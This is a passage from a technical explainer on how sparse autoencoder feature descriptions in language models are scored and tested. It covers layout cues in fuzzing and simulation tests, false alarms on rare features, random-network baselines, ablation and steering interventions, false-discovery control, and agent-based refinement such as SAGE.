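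OpenAI's simulation data also contains a cue, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. Predicting activity on every token of those five passages gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the passages in this order, so it can't have used the cue. But the result shows how much of a simulation score can come from recognising active passages without identifying which tokens in them are active.

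The language models may not have used the fuzzing cues either. The middle-token rule gives the wrong answer on 16 items per scorer, and the models answered 14 or 15 of these correctly. However, their accuracy was correlated with the accuracy of the mark-counting rule, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The models may have used the number of marks, or the models and the rule may both do better on features that activate sharply.

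Chen then tested whether the position cue changes which features score highest. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text. It simulated 49 features twice, once on Neuronpedia's passages and once on 64-token windows of web text in which the peak could fall anywhere. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.732, compared with 0.512 between the Neuronpedia scores and those of a middle-token guess. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, the test did not show that the cue reorders the features. It could have missed a partial effect, because on artificial rankings it detected reordering only when the layout contributed at least 60% of the weight.

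Results on the natural windows also show that a description can affect the score. Jev scored 0.331 on them with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which paired each feature with a description of something else. The best fixed-position guess scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's passages, at 0.478, but those passages were also shorter and more of them were activating, so the cue may not explain the whole difference.

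### Rare codes and false alarms

Suppose a feature is active on 0.01% of passages. A scorer using the feature's description flags 80% of the passages where the feature is active and 10% of the passages where it is inactive, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. In a million passages, the feature is active on 100. The scorer flags 80 of those, along with 99,990 passages where the feature is inactive, so the feature is active on fewer than one in 1,000 flagged passages.

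In general, if a feature is active on a share π of passages, and the scorer has recall r and false-alarm rate f, its precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A balanced test sets π to one half, which gives a precision of 89% in this example. At the feature's natural rate, the precision is 0.08%.

For half of the flagged passages to be active, the scorer would have to flag no more than about one inactive passage in 12,500. Tests of the usual size can't measure a rate that low. Even if a scorer makes no mistakes on 100 inactive passages, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. Many recent tests are even smaller. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses ten active and ten inactive passages per neuron, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses five of each for features that activate as rarely as 6 times in 10 million.

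Balanced accuracy can also rank the wrong description first. For example, the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" might be active in 100 of a million passages, while 1,000 passages contain "stop". The description "the word stop" would then have a balanced accuracy of 0.9995, although 900 of its 1,000 positive predictions are wrong. "Stop after don't" would get only 0.80 because it finds 60 of the 100 passages, although all its positive predictions are right. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, ranks the narrow description higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.18 for the broad one.

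Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 such measures for this kind of bias. They started with the correct labels for a unit, which state for each input whether the unit's concept is present. In one check they removed half of the positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the other they added an equal number of false ones, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should fall in both cases. The table gives the percentage of units for which it fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several vision and language models:

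| Measure | Half the labels removed | False labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |

Balanced accuracy, AUROC and top-and-random correlation, the usual scores for detection, fuzzing and simulation, often fail to penalise a description that is too broad because features are rarely active. If a feature is active on 100 of a million passages, wrongly labelling another 100 as active lowers balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.99995 but F1 from 1 to 0.67. In a theoretical version of this test, false labels noticeably lowered every measure except recall when the unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. Errors in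 real descriptions aren't random, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they used real broader categories instead of random extra labels.

The bias doesn't always change a study's conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues rescored their features on random text alone. The scores were much lower than on sets that mixed top-activating and random text, but sparse features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

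Better measures also can't reveal a counterexample that the corpus doesn't contain. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description "Tom" gets a perfect score. When the same paper used regular expressions as the ground truth, about half of the features had nearly perfect descriptions, with F1 scores of at least 0.995. The descriptions of the rest were too broad, to varying degrees.

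### Good scores on untrained networks

A description can be accurate and still show little about what a network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model's initial weights, before any training;
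- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding tables kept;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for each token every time the token occurs.

Heap and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest model. For two of the models, they also trained SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million and got similar results.

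Layout cues are unlikely to explain the result, because the control's test items came from the same pipeline. The result also doesn't contradict the low fuzzing scores that Paulo and colleagues found for a random SAE. They used an untrained SAE on a trained transformer, whereas here the SAEs were trained and some of the transformers weren't.

The likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each token a consistent vector. In the 6.9B model at initialisation, one feature's strongest activations were all on the word "papers", and the explainer correctly identified that word. The control removes this consistency, leaving nothing for the SAE to find. Random layers can also preserve sparse structure in their input. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z just as sparse. Heap and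 colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

A second measurement did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens,

−Σ pₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks but not in the random ones. Some features of the trained 6.9B model had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, so their descriptions captured something shared by many different words. The random networks had no such features.

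So a high average score doesn't show that a network has learned the features described. Heap and colleagues stress that their results don't rule out SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones. Their experiments cover one family of models and one explainer, and text may be a special case because individual words are already sparse and meaningful. They cite earlier work on chess games in which SAEs recovered considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

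### Scores that depend on the settings

Averages can also mislead when researchers use them to compare SAE designs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* estimated how much the text collection, the draw of examples and the SAE design each contribute to the total variation in scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, the text collection accounted for 50% and the design for 11%.

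The differences between designs weren't consistent either. On Pythia-160M, two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation but by only 0.01 in fuzzing. A researcher who ran one test on one draw of examples could easily have attributed a difference to the design when it came from the examples.

Picking out individual features is even riskier. The paper compares two lists of top-scoring features by their Jaccard overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two random lists of ten from 250 features would share 0.4 features on average, for an overlap of about 0.02. When the researchers switched between the Pile and C4, another collection of web text, the lists of the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped at only 0.68 times the chance level. Some features are specific to one kind of text, but that is a weak explanation for the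 low overlap because both collections are general.

Descriptions from different runs stayed similar in wording and meaning even when their scores changed substantially, so comparing the descriptions doesn't reveal the problem. The experiments used one scorer and one layer per model, so the exact percentages may not hold in other set-ups.

### A bad description or an unreadable code?

A low score is also ambiguous, because the explainer may have missed a simple pattern or there may be no pattern to find. One feature in a randomised Pythia-6.9B had "lat" as the active token in all three of its published top examples. The explainer's description was "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Judging by those examples, the feature had a simple pattern that the description missed.

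*FADE* (2025) splits the single score into four to help locate the fault. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains how to compute them:

- Clarity: a language model writes new texts from the description, and these should activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- Responsiveness: existing texts that match the description should activate the feature more strongly than texts that don't.
- Purity: the texts that activate the feature most strongly should match the description.
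- Faithfulness: strengthening the feature should move the model's output towards the description, a question about effects that the other three leave out.

For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates how well each text matches the description on a scale from 0 to 2, and the calculation leaves out texts rated 1, which are doubtful matches. Suppose a feature responds to both "bank" and "river", but its description mentions only banks. Texts about banks will activate it, so clarity will be high. But many of its strongest activations will be on rivers, which lowers purity and suggests the description covers only part of the feature.

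Each of these scores has weaknesses. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based on generated text favour descriptions that are too narrow, because the generated text never includes cases the description leaves out. Purity depends heavily on which examples are sampled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the sample accounted for 67% of the variation in purity on one model and 62% on the other.

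Researchers can also evaluate a feature without describing it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a person or a language model five passages and ask which is the odd one out. Four activate the same feature at similar strengths, and the fifth activates only other features. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If people can do this reliably, the feature has a recognisable pattern, whether or not anyone can put it into words. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.

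The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs but were usually lower, so Claude probably wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see.

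People's intruder scores had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores for the same features. Fuzzing therefore accounts for about half of the variation in how readable people found the features. The rest may come from the descriptions, differences between the tasks, or chance, since each person saw only 10 to 20 sets per feature. A feature with a high intruder score and a low fuzzing score is a good candidate for a new description. If both scores are low, a stronger explainer is less likely to help.

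In a variation on the task, all five passages activated the feature, but at different strengths. When four came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. For many features, then, the passages with weak activations look different from those with strong ones.

Paulo and Belrose mark about as many tokens in the intruder as in the other passages, which largely removes the counting cue. But they place the intruder's marks at random, so a reader might spot it because its marked tokens have nothing in common. The task also can't solve the problem of untrained networks, because the intruder is easy to find when a feature is active only on "papers".

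A third possibility is that the description is accurate but the code itself is arbitrary. *DECODE* reports that an expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both descriptions were accurate, and the expert noticed the odd boundary only when reading them side by side. The experts in the study made little use of interpretability scores.

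### Controls for a trustworthy score

The simplest control is to run the test again with shuffled descriptions. If the score barely falls, it depends mostly on something other than the descriptions. But a wrong description can mislead a scorer, so the shuffled score may be lower than what is possible with no description. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features. With shuffled descriptions, its score fell to 31% of that. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of the original score. Researchers should therefore also report the best score that a rule or model can get on the same items without the description.

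The items can be fixed. Cutting passages at random offsets removes the position cue. For fuzzing, Chen proposes marking each inactive passage at the same positions as a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length. A rule that uses only the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, though nobody has tested such items. Recomputing activations on the new passages also requires including the start-of-text token if the SAE was trained with it. When Chen left it out, the values had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, because the first real token then accounted for most of the SAE's activity.

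A test needs far more inactive passages than active ones to expose false alarms, and it should report precision or F1 at the code's natural frequency. For a code that is active on 0.01% of passages, this means tens of thousands of inactive passages, which is too many to test for every code in a large collection. A realistic compromise is to run this test on the codes that a conclusion depends on and use near misses for the rest.

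Claims about what a network has learned also need a comparison with SAEs trained on a randomised copy of the network. For comparisons between SAEs, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating the test with newly drawn examples. It treats scores as unreliable if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. In its own repeated tests, the correlation was below 0.5 for every measure on both models.

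## How is a proposed role tested by intervening on the code?

Even a perfect score for predicting where a code is active doesn't show that the model uses the code. A feature that is active on legal text may help later layers choose legal vocabulary, or it may only accompany something else that does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two coordinates of an activation are always equal, but the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it doesn't affect the output. An intervention can reveal which coordinate the output depends on because it changes one and leaves the other alone, which never happens on ordinary text.

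### Ablating, clamping and steering

An SAE doesn't reproduce an activation exactly, so an intervention has to preserve the part it misses. For an activation x with reconstruction x̂, that part is the error r = x − x̂. Researchers compute r before the edit, change one coefficient, decode the result and add r back. Everything then cancels except the change to that one feature. If fⱼ is the feature's coefficient and vⱼ its direction, the standard interventions replace x with one of these:

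- Ablation sets the coefficient to zero: x′ = x − fⱼvⱼ
- Clamping sets it to a chosen value c: x′ = x + (c − fⱼ)vⱼ
- Additive steering adds a fixed amount s of the direction: x′ = x + svⱼ

The small SAE from the first section, with its offsets lowered to −1, encodes the activation (3, 1) with coefficients 2, 0 and 0. Its reconstruction is (2, 0), so the error is (1, 1). With the error added back, ablating the first feature leaves (1, 1), clamping its coefficient to 5 gives (6, 1), and adding 5 to its coefficient gives (8, 1). Without the error, ablation would leave (0, 0), and a change in the output could come from the missing (1, 1) instead of the feature.

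*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes a set of features in Gemma 2 2B that handles subject-verb agreement. Removing the SAE errors from this set completely destroyed the model's performance on the task. An experiment that dropped the error would therefore make almost any feature look essential.

Ablation should also remove only what the feature contributes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) at first erased the feature's whole direction from the activation, then switched to subtracting the feature's own contribution. In the example, erasing the direction would leave (0, 1), because it also removes the part of the error in that direction.

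Ablation and steering test different claims. Ablation changes something only where the feature is active, so it tests whether the model needs the feature there. Steering works on any text and tests whether the feature is enough to produce the effect. Ablation also has no strength to tune, which is why *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses it to compare features from different SAEs. (For quantised codes, the counterpart is swapping one code for another, as in the state machine.)

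### What to measure

The most sensitive measurement is the change in the next token's logits or probabilities when the same prompt is run with and without the intervention. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raised this to 0.403.

Task accuracy would not have shown this effect, because the model's top answer stayed the same. Accuracy is still useful for checking whether a feature matters in practice. Generated text can show effects that build up over several sentences, but someone has to judge whether the text fits the description.

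### Claude and the Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known demonstration examined generated text to test the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the model uses this feature to represent the bridge, strengthening it should make the model mention the bridge when discussing other topics. According to a published summary of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers raised the feature to ten times its maximum value in the training data, and Claude identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* also reports that Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge when researchers strengthened the feature.

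The researchers could have predicted this result beforehand. But Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes these early experiments as qualitative checks of whether outputs changed in intuitive ways. Researchers can interpret the results of such checks generously, and a few striking cases can't show how often a description predicts a feature's effect.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues turned this kind of check into an automatic score. They first excluded features that were active on fewer than 200 of 10 million tokens. For each remaining feature, the procedure is:

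1. Sample 40 passages of 64 tokens that activate the feature, with eight from each fifth of its strength range. Cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active.
2. Give ten of these prompts to the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, along with the next tokens that the intervention promotes most. The explainer writes a short description of what the feature promotes, such as "numbers".
3. For each of the other 30 prompts, let the model write up to eight tokens normally and up to eight with the feature strengthened.
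4. Give each text to the scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, followed by "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". Record the log probability that the scorer assigns to the description as the next words.

The score is the average rise in that log probability:

S = average over prompts of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

where z is the description. Suppose the description has a log probability of −9 after the normal text and −6.5 after the steered text. The rise is 2.5, so the steered text made the description about 12 times as likely. If a second prompt gives a rise of 0.5, the score over both is 1.5.

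The explainer writes this description from the feature's effects, without being told which earlier tokens activated the feature. A high score therefore shows that the effect is easy to describe. Researchers would have to score an input-side description to find out whether it also predicts the effect.

### Why the strength must be equal

A strong enough intervention has an effect that any explainer can easily describe, such as making the model write "Asia" after every prompt, even if the feature normally does something much subtler. Comparing one feature at low strength with another at high strength would therefore mostly measure the difference in strength.

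Paulo and colleagues therefore measure strength by how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities:

σ = average over prompts of KL(P ‖ Q)

Here P is the normal distribution and Q is the distribution under the intervention. If the model normally gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, an intervention that changes these to 0.75 and 0.25 has a divergence of 0.14, and one that changes them to 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.51. For each feature, a binary search adjusts the added amount until the average divergence is within 10% of a target. Features can then have the same σ even if they need very different added amounts to reach it.

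For layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared the scores with two baselines. The first used an SAE with 131,072 random directions, to check whether steering in any direction at the same strength would have a describable effect. The second shuffled the descriptions among the trained features, to check whether steered text makes any description more likely. The trained features with their own descriptions scored higher than both baselines, and their advantage over random directions grew at higher steering strengths.

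Scores were also higher in later layers, probably because they are closer to the output. Random features had no interpretable effects even in those layers. At layer 32, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features, such as the one for words about reputation, are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them.

Eight new tokens are enough to reveal a feature that promotes particular words, but probably too few to reveal one that changes the structure of an argument or the tone of a whole reply.

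### Whether activity scores find the features that matter

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs, but this can miss features that affect the behaviour. One activity-based method ranked the feature that affected "Turkish" only 23rd of 39 candidates. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activation four times as much as ablating the "Turkish" feature, but moved the probability only from 0.349 to 0.353. Guo and colleagues selected this example afterwards as an illustration, so their wider tests are better evidence.

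Those tests covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE each, on tasks such as addition and naming a country's capital. The outcome was the log probability of the correct answer. For each feature, the researchers fitted a slope relating this outcome to the amount of the feature's direction in the activation at the last token. Taken literally, the slope predicts how steering the feature will change the outcome.

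They then took the features with the steepest slopes, up to ten per task, and steered each one slightly up and down. The slopes were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real effects. The slope and the effect had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of the features, depending on the model. Noise in the slopes could explain much of this disagreement, but the signs were still opposite in 22 of the 80 cases where both the slope and the effect were clearly different from zero.

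Ranking is a fairer test, since few people would read a slope that literally. Guo and colleagues looked at 28 combinations of model and task in which the activity-based method had selected at least two candidate features. They steered each candidate by its highest recorded activation and noted which had the largest effect per unit of steering. The method's score had ranked that candidate first in 3 of the 28 cases, and the size of the slope had ranked it first in 1. Picking at random would succeed in about 3.

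A gradient did better, with 16 correct picks. The gradient ∇F(x) gives the change in the output F for a small nudge to each coordinate of x. For a planned edit Δ, the predicted effect is

Δ · ∇F(x)

If ablation changes an activation by (−2, 0) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.4), the predicted change is −0.2. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient for all features, which makes it practical to screen a large SAE. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses such linear approximations to find features that contribute to a behaviour.

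In ablations of single features, the gradient predicted the right sign for 91% to 97% of nonzero effects, compared with 17% to 35% for the slopes. The slopes did worse partly because they used only the last token, so they predicted no change for features active earlier in the prompt, and those predictions counted as wrong. Averaging over all positions removed most of this problem, but the predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's for 16% to 54% of features.

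Some activity scores are worse than others. When Guo and colleagues ablated groups of up to ten features on new prompts, groups chosen by gradient had larger effects than groups chosen by correlation or slope in all 28 combinations tested. The gradient groups had larger effects in only 23 combinations when compared with groups chosen by the method from the "Turkish" example, which accounts for features that are active together, and the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

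The experiments didn't test written descriptions, and a larger effect on the correct answer isn't necessarily the effect a description implies. But the argument behind the experiments applies to every score computed only from activity, including detection and fuzzing. Without further assumptions, no amount of activity data can determine the effect of moving an activation in a direction the data doesn't cover.

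### Testing many features

Interventions can also produce false discoveries. If 10,000 features have no effect on a task, testing each one at the 5% level will still flag about 500 as significant. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that measuring causal effects doesn't solve this problem. One remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies it to ablations of features that are active on only one token in the vocabulary.

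The usual version of this procedure assumes that researchers don't keep adding prompts until a result becomes significant. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) removes this restriction with an e-process, which works like a running bet against the claim that a feature has no effect. For example, a researcher starts with a stake of 1 and ablates the feature on one prompt after another, multiplying the stake by 1.5 whenever the correct answer becomes less likely and by 0.5 otherwise. If the ablation is as likely to help as to hurt, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check the stake after every prompt and stop at any time.

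Testing many features requires larger stakes. Under the e-BH procedure that Khera uses, reporting k features out of K at a false discovery rate of α requires the stakes for each reported feature to reach K/(kα). Reporting 6 out of 89 at 5% requires stakes of about 297 for each, or 15 successful prompts in a row in the example.

Khera tested 89 features of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. The method confirmed six features, five of which already had published descriptions that fit the task. On artificial data with known answers, it made no false discoveries in ten runs.

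Model-X knockoffs, the method that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes, found none of the 89. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features' activity, and a feature counts only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy. Khera built the copies with a Gaussian model, which may fit badly when most values are zero.

The other 83 features may still matter. Their effects may be too small to detect with the available prompts, or other features may serve the same function. Confirmation shows only that ablating a feature has a reliable effect, which could be tiny. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers confidence intervals for effect size that remain valid when researchers check them repeatedly. Its experiments covered circuits in GPT-2 small and an image model, not SAE features.

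Choosing and testing features on the same data would undermine either method. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* avoids this by using separate parts of its text to train the SAE, select features and test them.

### How interventions mislead

Large interventions push a feature to values that never occur on real text, as the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration did deliberately. When Guo and colleagues steered features from the activity-based selection by their highest recorded activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of them. At five times that amount, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. The effect at an extreme setting is therefore a poor guide to what a feature normally does. Testing a series of strengths, from small to near the recorded maximum, shows where the behaviour changes.

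Matching the KL divergence doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, since a feature with little influence needs a bigger push to reach the target. Reports should give both the KL divergence and the size of the push as a multiple of the feature's maximum.

Zero can also be an unusual value for a feature that is nearly always on. Mean ablation replaces the coefficient with its average f̄ⱼ, which gives x′ = x + (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ)vⱼ. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a physics model, instead uses values from donor inputs.

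Later layers may compensate for an ablation. Suppose a feature directly adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, but a later attention head contributes an extra 1.5 when the feature is missing. Ablation then lowers the logit by only 0.5, and the feature looks unimportant. Holding the later layers' outputs at their values from the normal run would show the full drop of 2. Both numbers are worth reporting, because 2 measures the feature's direct contribution and 0.5 measures how much the model depends on it. Researchers can also restore selected later features to trace how the ablation's effect spreads. In the Gemma experiment on SAE errors, restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers completely reversed the loss of performance.

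Several features can share a role, such as signaling that a noun is plural. If three features do this, ablating any one of them may change little. The control is to ablate all three together and compare the effect with that of ablating other groups of three features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* combines up to eight features from one SAE to reproduce the contribution of a single feature from another.

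Adding up the predicted effects of ablating individual features isn't a reliable substitute for ablating them together. Guo and colleagues ablated two groups of ten features on a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language. Based on the summed gradient predictions, the log probability of "Italian" should have risen by 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations, but it fell by 0.14 and 0.07.

Steering can also make the text less fluent. For example, a model that only repeats "bridge" would pass a test that searches for that word. To catch this, researchers can measure the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text, how repetitive that text is, and whether accuracy on unrelated tasks falls. Fluency and fit to the description need separate scores, because a single score could hide a trade-off between them.

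Ablation needs a similar check for specificity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* compares each feature with three control features that have similar average activation. If ablating a feature described as "plural nouns" hurts verb agreement no more than ablating its controls does, the drop in performance is not evidence for the description.

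## Can an agent form and test its own hypotheses about a code?

A one-shot explainer writes its description and never learns how well it predicts the code's activity. An agent uses test results to revise the description. Here, an agent is a language model that chooses its own next step and can call tools, including one that runs the studied model on any text and returns the code's activity. It works in a loop:

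1. Propose one or more descriptions from activating examples.
2. Write new texts on which each description predicts that the code will be active or inactive.
3. Run the texts through the model and record the code's activity.
4. Keep, revise or drop each description, then return to step 2.

An agent can write counterexamples that a corpus lacks, such as "Goodbye Tom" for a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello".

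### A description that failed on "won't"

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines a feature from layer 23 of Qwen3-4B. The one-shot description of the feature was English negative contractions using "n't". This fits an example containing "can't" as well as any narrower description would, but it also predicts activation on "won't" and "don't". The agent tested both words, and the feature's activation was zero each time.

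These counterexamples ruled out the broad description, and the agent settled on the "'t" that follows "can". In its final description, the agent added that the feature still activates when the spelling, punctuation or line breaks change, and that it also shows some activity on other tokens.

Tests can also show which inputs a description should cover. For a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to thread locks in code, the agent confirmed that the feature activates on lock constructs in several programming languages. The feature stayed at its baseline on the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", so the word "lock" alone wasn't the cause.

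### Early agents and functions with known answers

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had already tried a short version of this loop on GPT-2's neurons. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, measured the neurons' activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise its descriptions, which raised the scores.

In the same year, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues built FIND, a benchmark of numerical and text functions whose true descriptions they knew. An agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and describes the function without access to its code. The agents did better than earlier methods but, according to MIT's announcement, still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They tended to capture a function's overall behaviour and miss local details. For example, if a function doubles every number except those between 40 and 45, an agent that tests only 1, 10 and 100 would miss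 the exception.

An agent could make the same mistake with the "sta" feature from *DECODE* if it never tested "state".

MAIA (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to neurons in vision models. A vision-language model with a set of tools finds images that activate a neuron, generates new ones to test its hypotheses, and revises its description.

### SAGE

SAGE applies the loop to sparse features. It starts from the ten strongest activating passages on Neuronpedia and asks for several competing descriptions, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. GPT-5 does all the work: it proposes descriptions, writes test texts, analyses the activations and reviews the evidence. After each test, a description has one of four outcomes:

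- Accept: the text activated the feature strongly, as predicted.
- Reject: repeated tests failed or contradicted the description.
- Refine: the result matched in part, so the agent rewrites the description and tests it again.
- Refute: the result contradicted the description, but the agent keeps it for now and tries a different text to find out why.

The loop stops when the agent has accepted or rejected every description, or when it reaches a limit on turns. A review step can then add two or three more tests per description, for at most three rounds. Finally, the agent combines the accepted descriptions.

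An agent's description of a feature can include several unrelated meanings. The description of one early-layer Qwen feature covers "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but excludes similar words such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". A one-shot explainer limited to a single phrase would probably have given a vaguer description.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 120 features, ten chosen at random from each of four layers in three models. The Qwen features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. The baseline was Neuronpedia's one-shot method, which also used GPT-5 and the same activating passages.

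They used two measures. For generative accuracy, a language model writes new sentences from the description, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half the maximum in its top ten passages. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on held-out passages. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
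|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Across all 12 layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is on the measure that most resembles SAGE's own procedure, which also writes texts from a description and checks whether they activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues found that generative tests also favour narrow descriptions. For example, the description "can't" could get a perfect score even if the feature were also active on "couldn't".

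The predictive test may understate the benefit, though. Its passages come from groups with high, medium and low activation, and few are likely to contain the word "won't", which distinguishes the two descriptions of the Qwen feature.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *From Input to Output*, where they ran SAGE on 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. They measured whether the features activated on texts that fit the description and stayed inactive on texts just outside it. SAGE scored 78.3%, while the unrevised first descriptions from their own agent, DAFI, scored 82.1%. This is weak evidence against SAGE because developers usually know how to get the best results from their own system, but it suggests that a good first description can do as well as a long investigation.

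### Looking for close negatives

One-shot descriptions are often too broad, and they ignore features with several meanings. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, changes three parts of the process to address these faults.

First, it tests descriptions on close negatives, which are inactive sentences chosen for their similarity rather than at random. For the "can't" feature, a useful close negative would contain "won't". Second, it divides a description into components, so a feature that responds to both "amnesty" and "hamstring" doesn't need a single phrase that covers both. Third, it refines descriptions through a tree-based search, which can abandon a poor revision and continue from another branch, whereas a single chain of revisions has to build on the poor one.

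Ma and colleagues report that the component format and the tree-based search both improve the descriptions, and that close negatives expose biases in existing methods. The finding about close negatives agrees with the lower scores on near misses in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, use counterexamples to test a more ambitious description, that a feature represents reasoning. Researchers often look for such features by comparing a model's activity on reasoning and other text. But a feature found this way might respond only to words that are common in reasoning, such as "therefore". The paper gives a reason to expect this. In a simplified mathematical analysis, it shows that a sparsity penalty can preserve a simple, stable cue and suppress the varied content that accompanies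 it.

One framework combines two tests. The first inserts tokens into a text to see whether they alone activate the feature. For example, if adding "therefore" to a recipe activates a supposed reasoning feature, that feature can activate without any reasoning in the text. In the second test, a language model searches for counterexamples.

### An agent that did no better than one prompt

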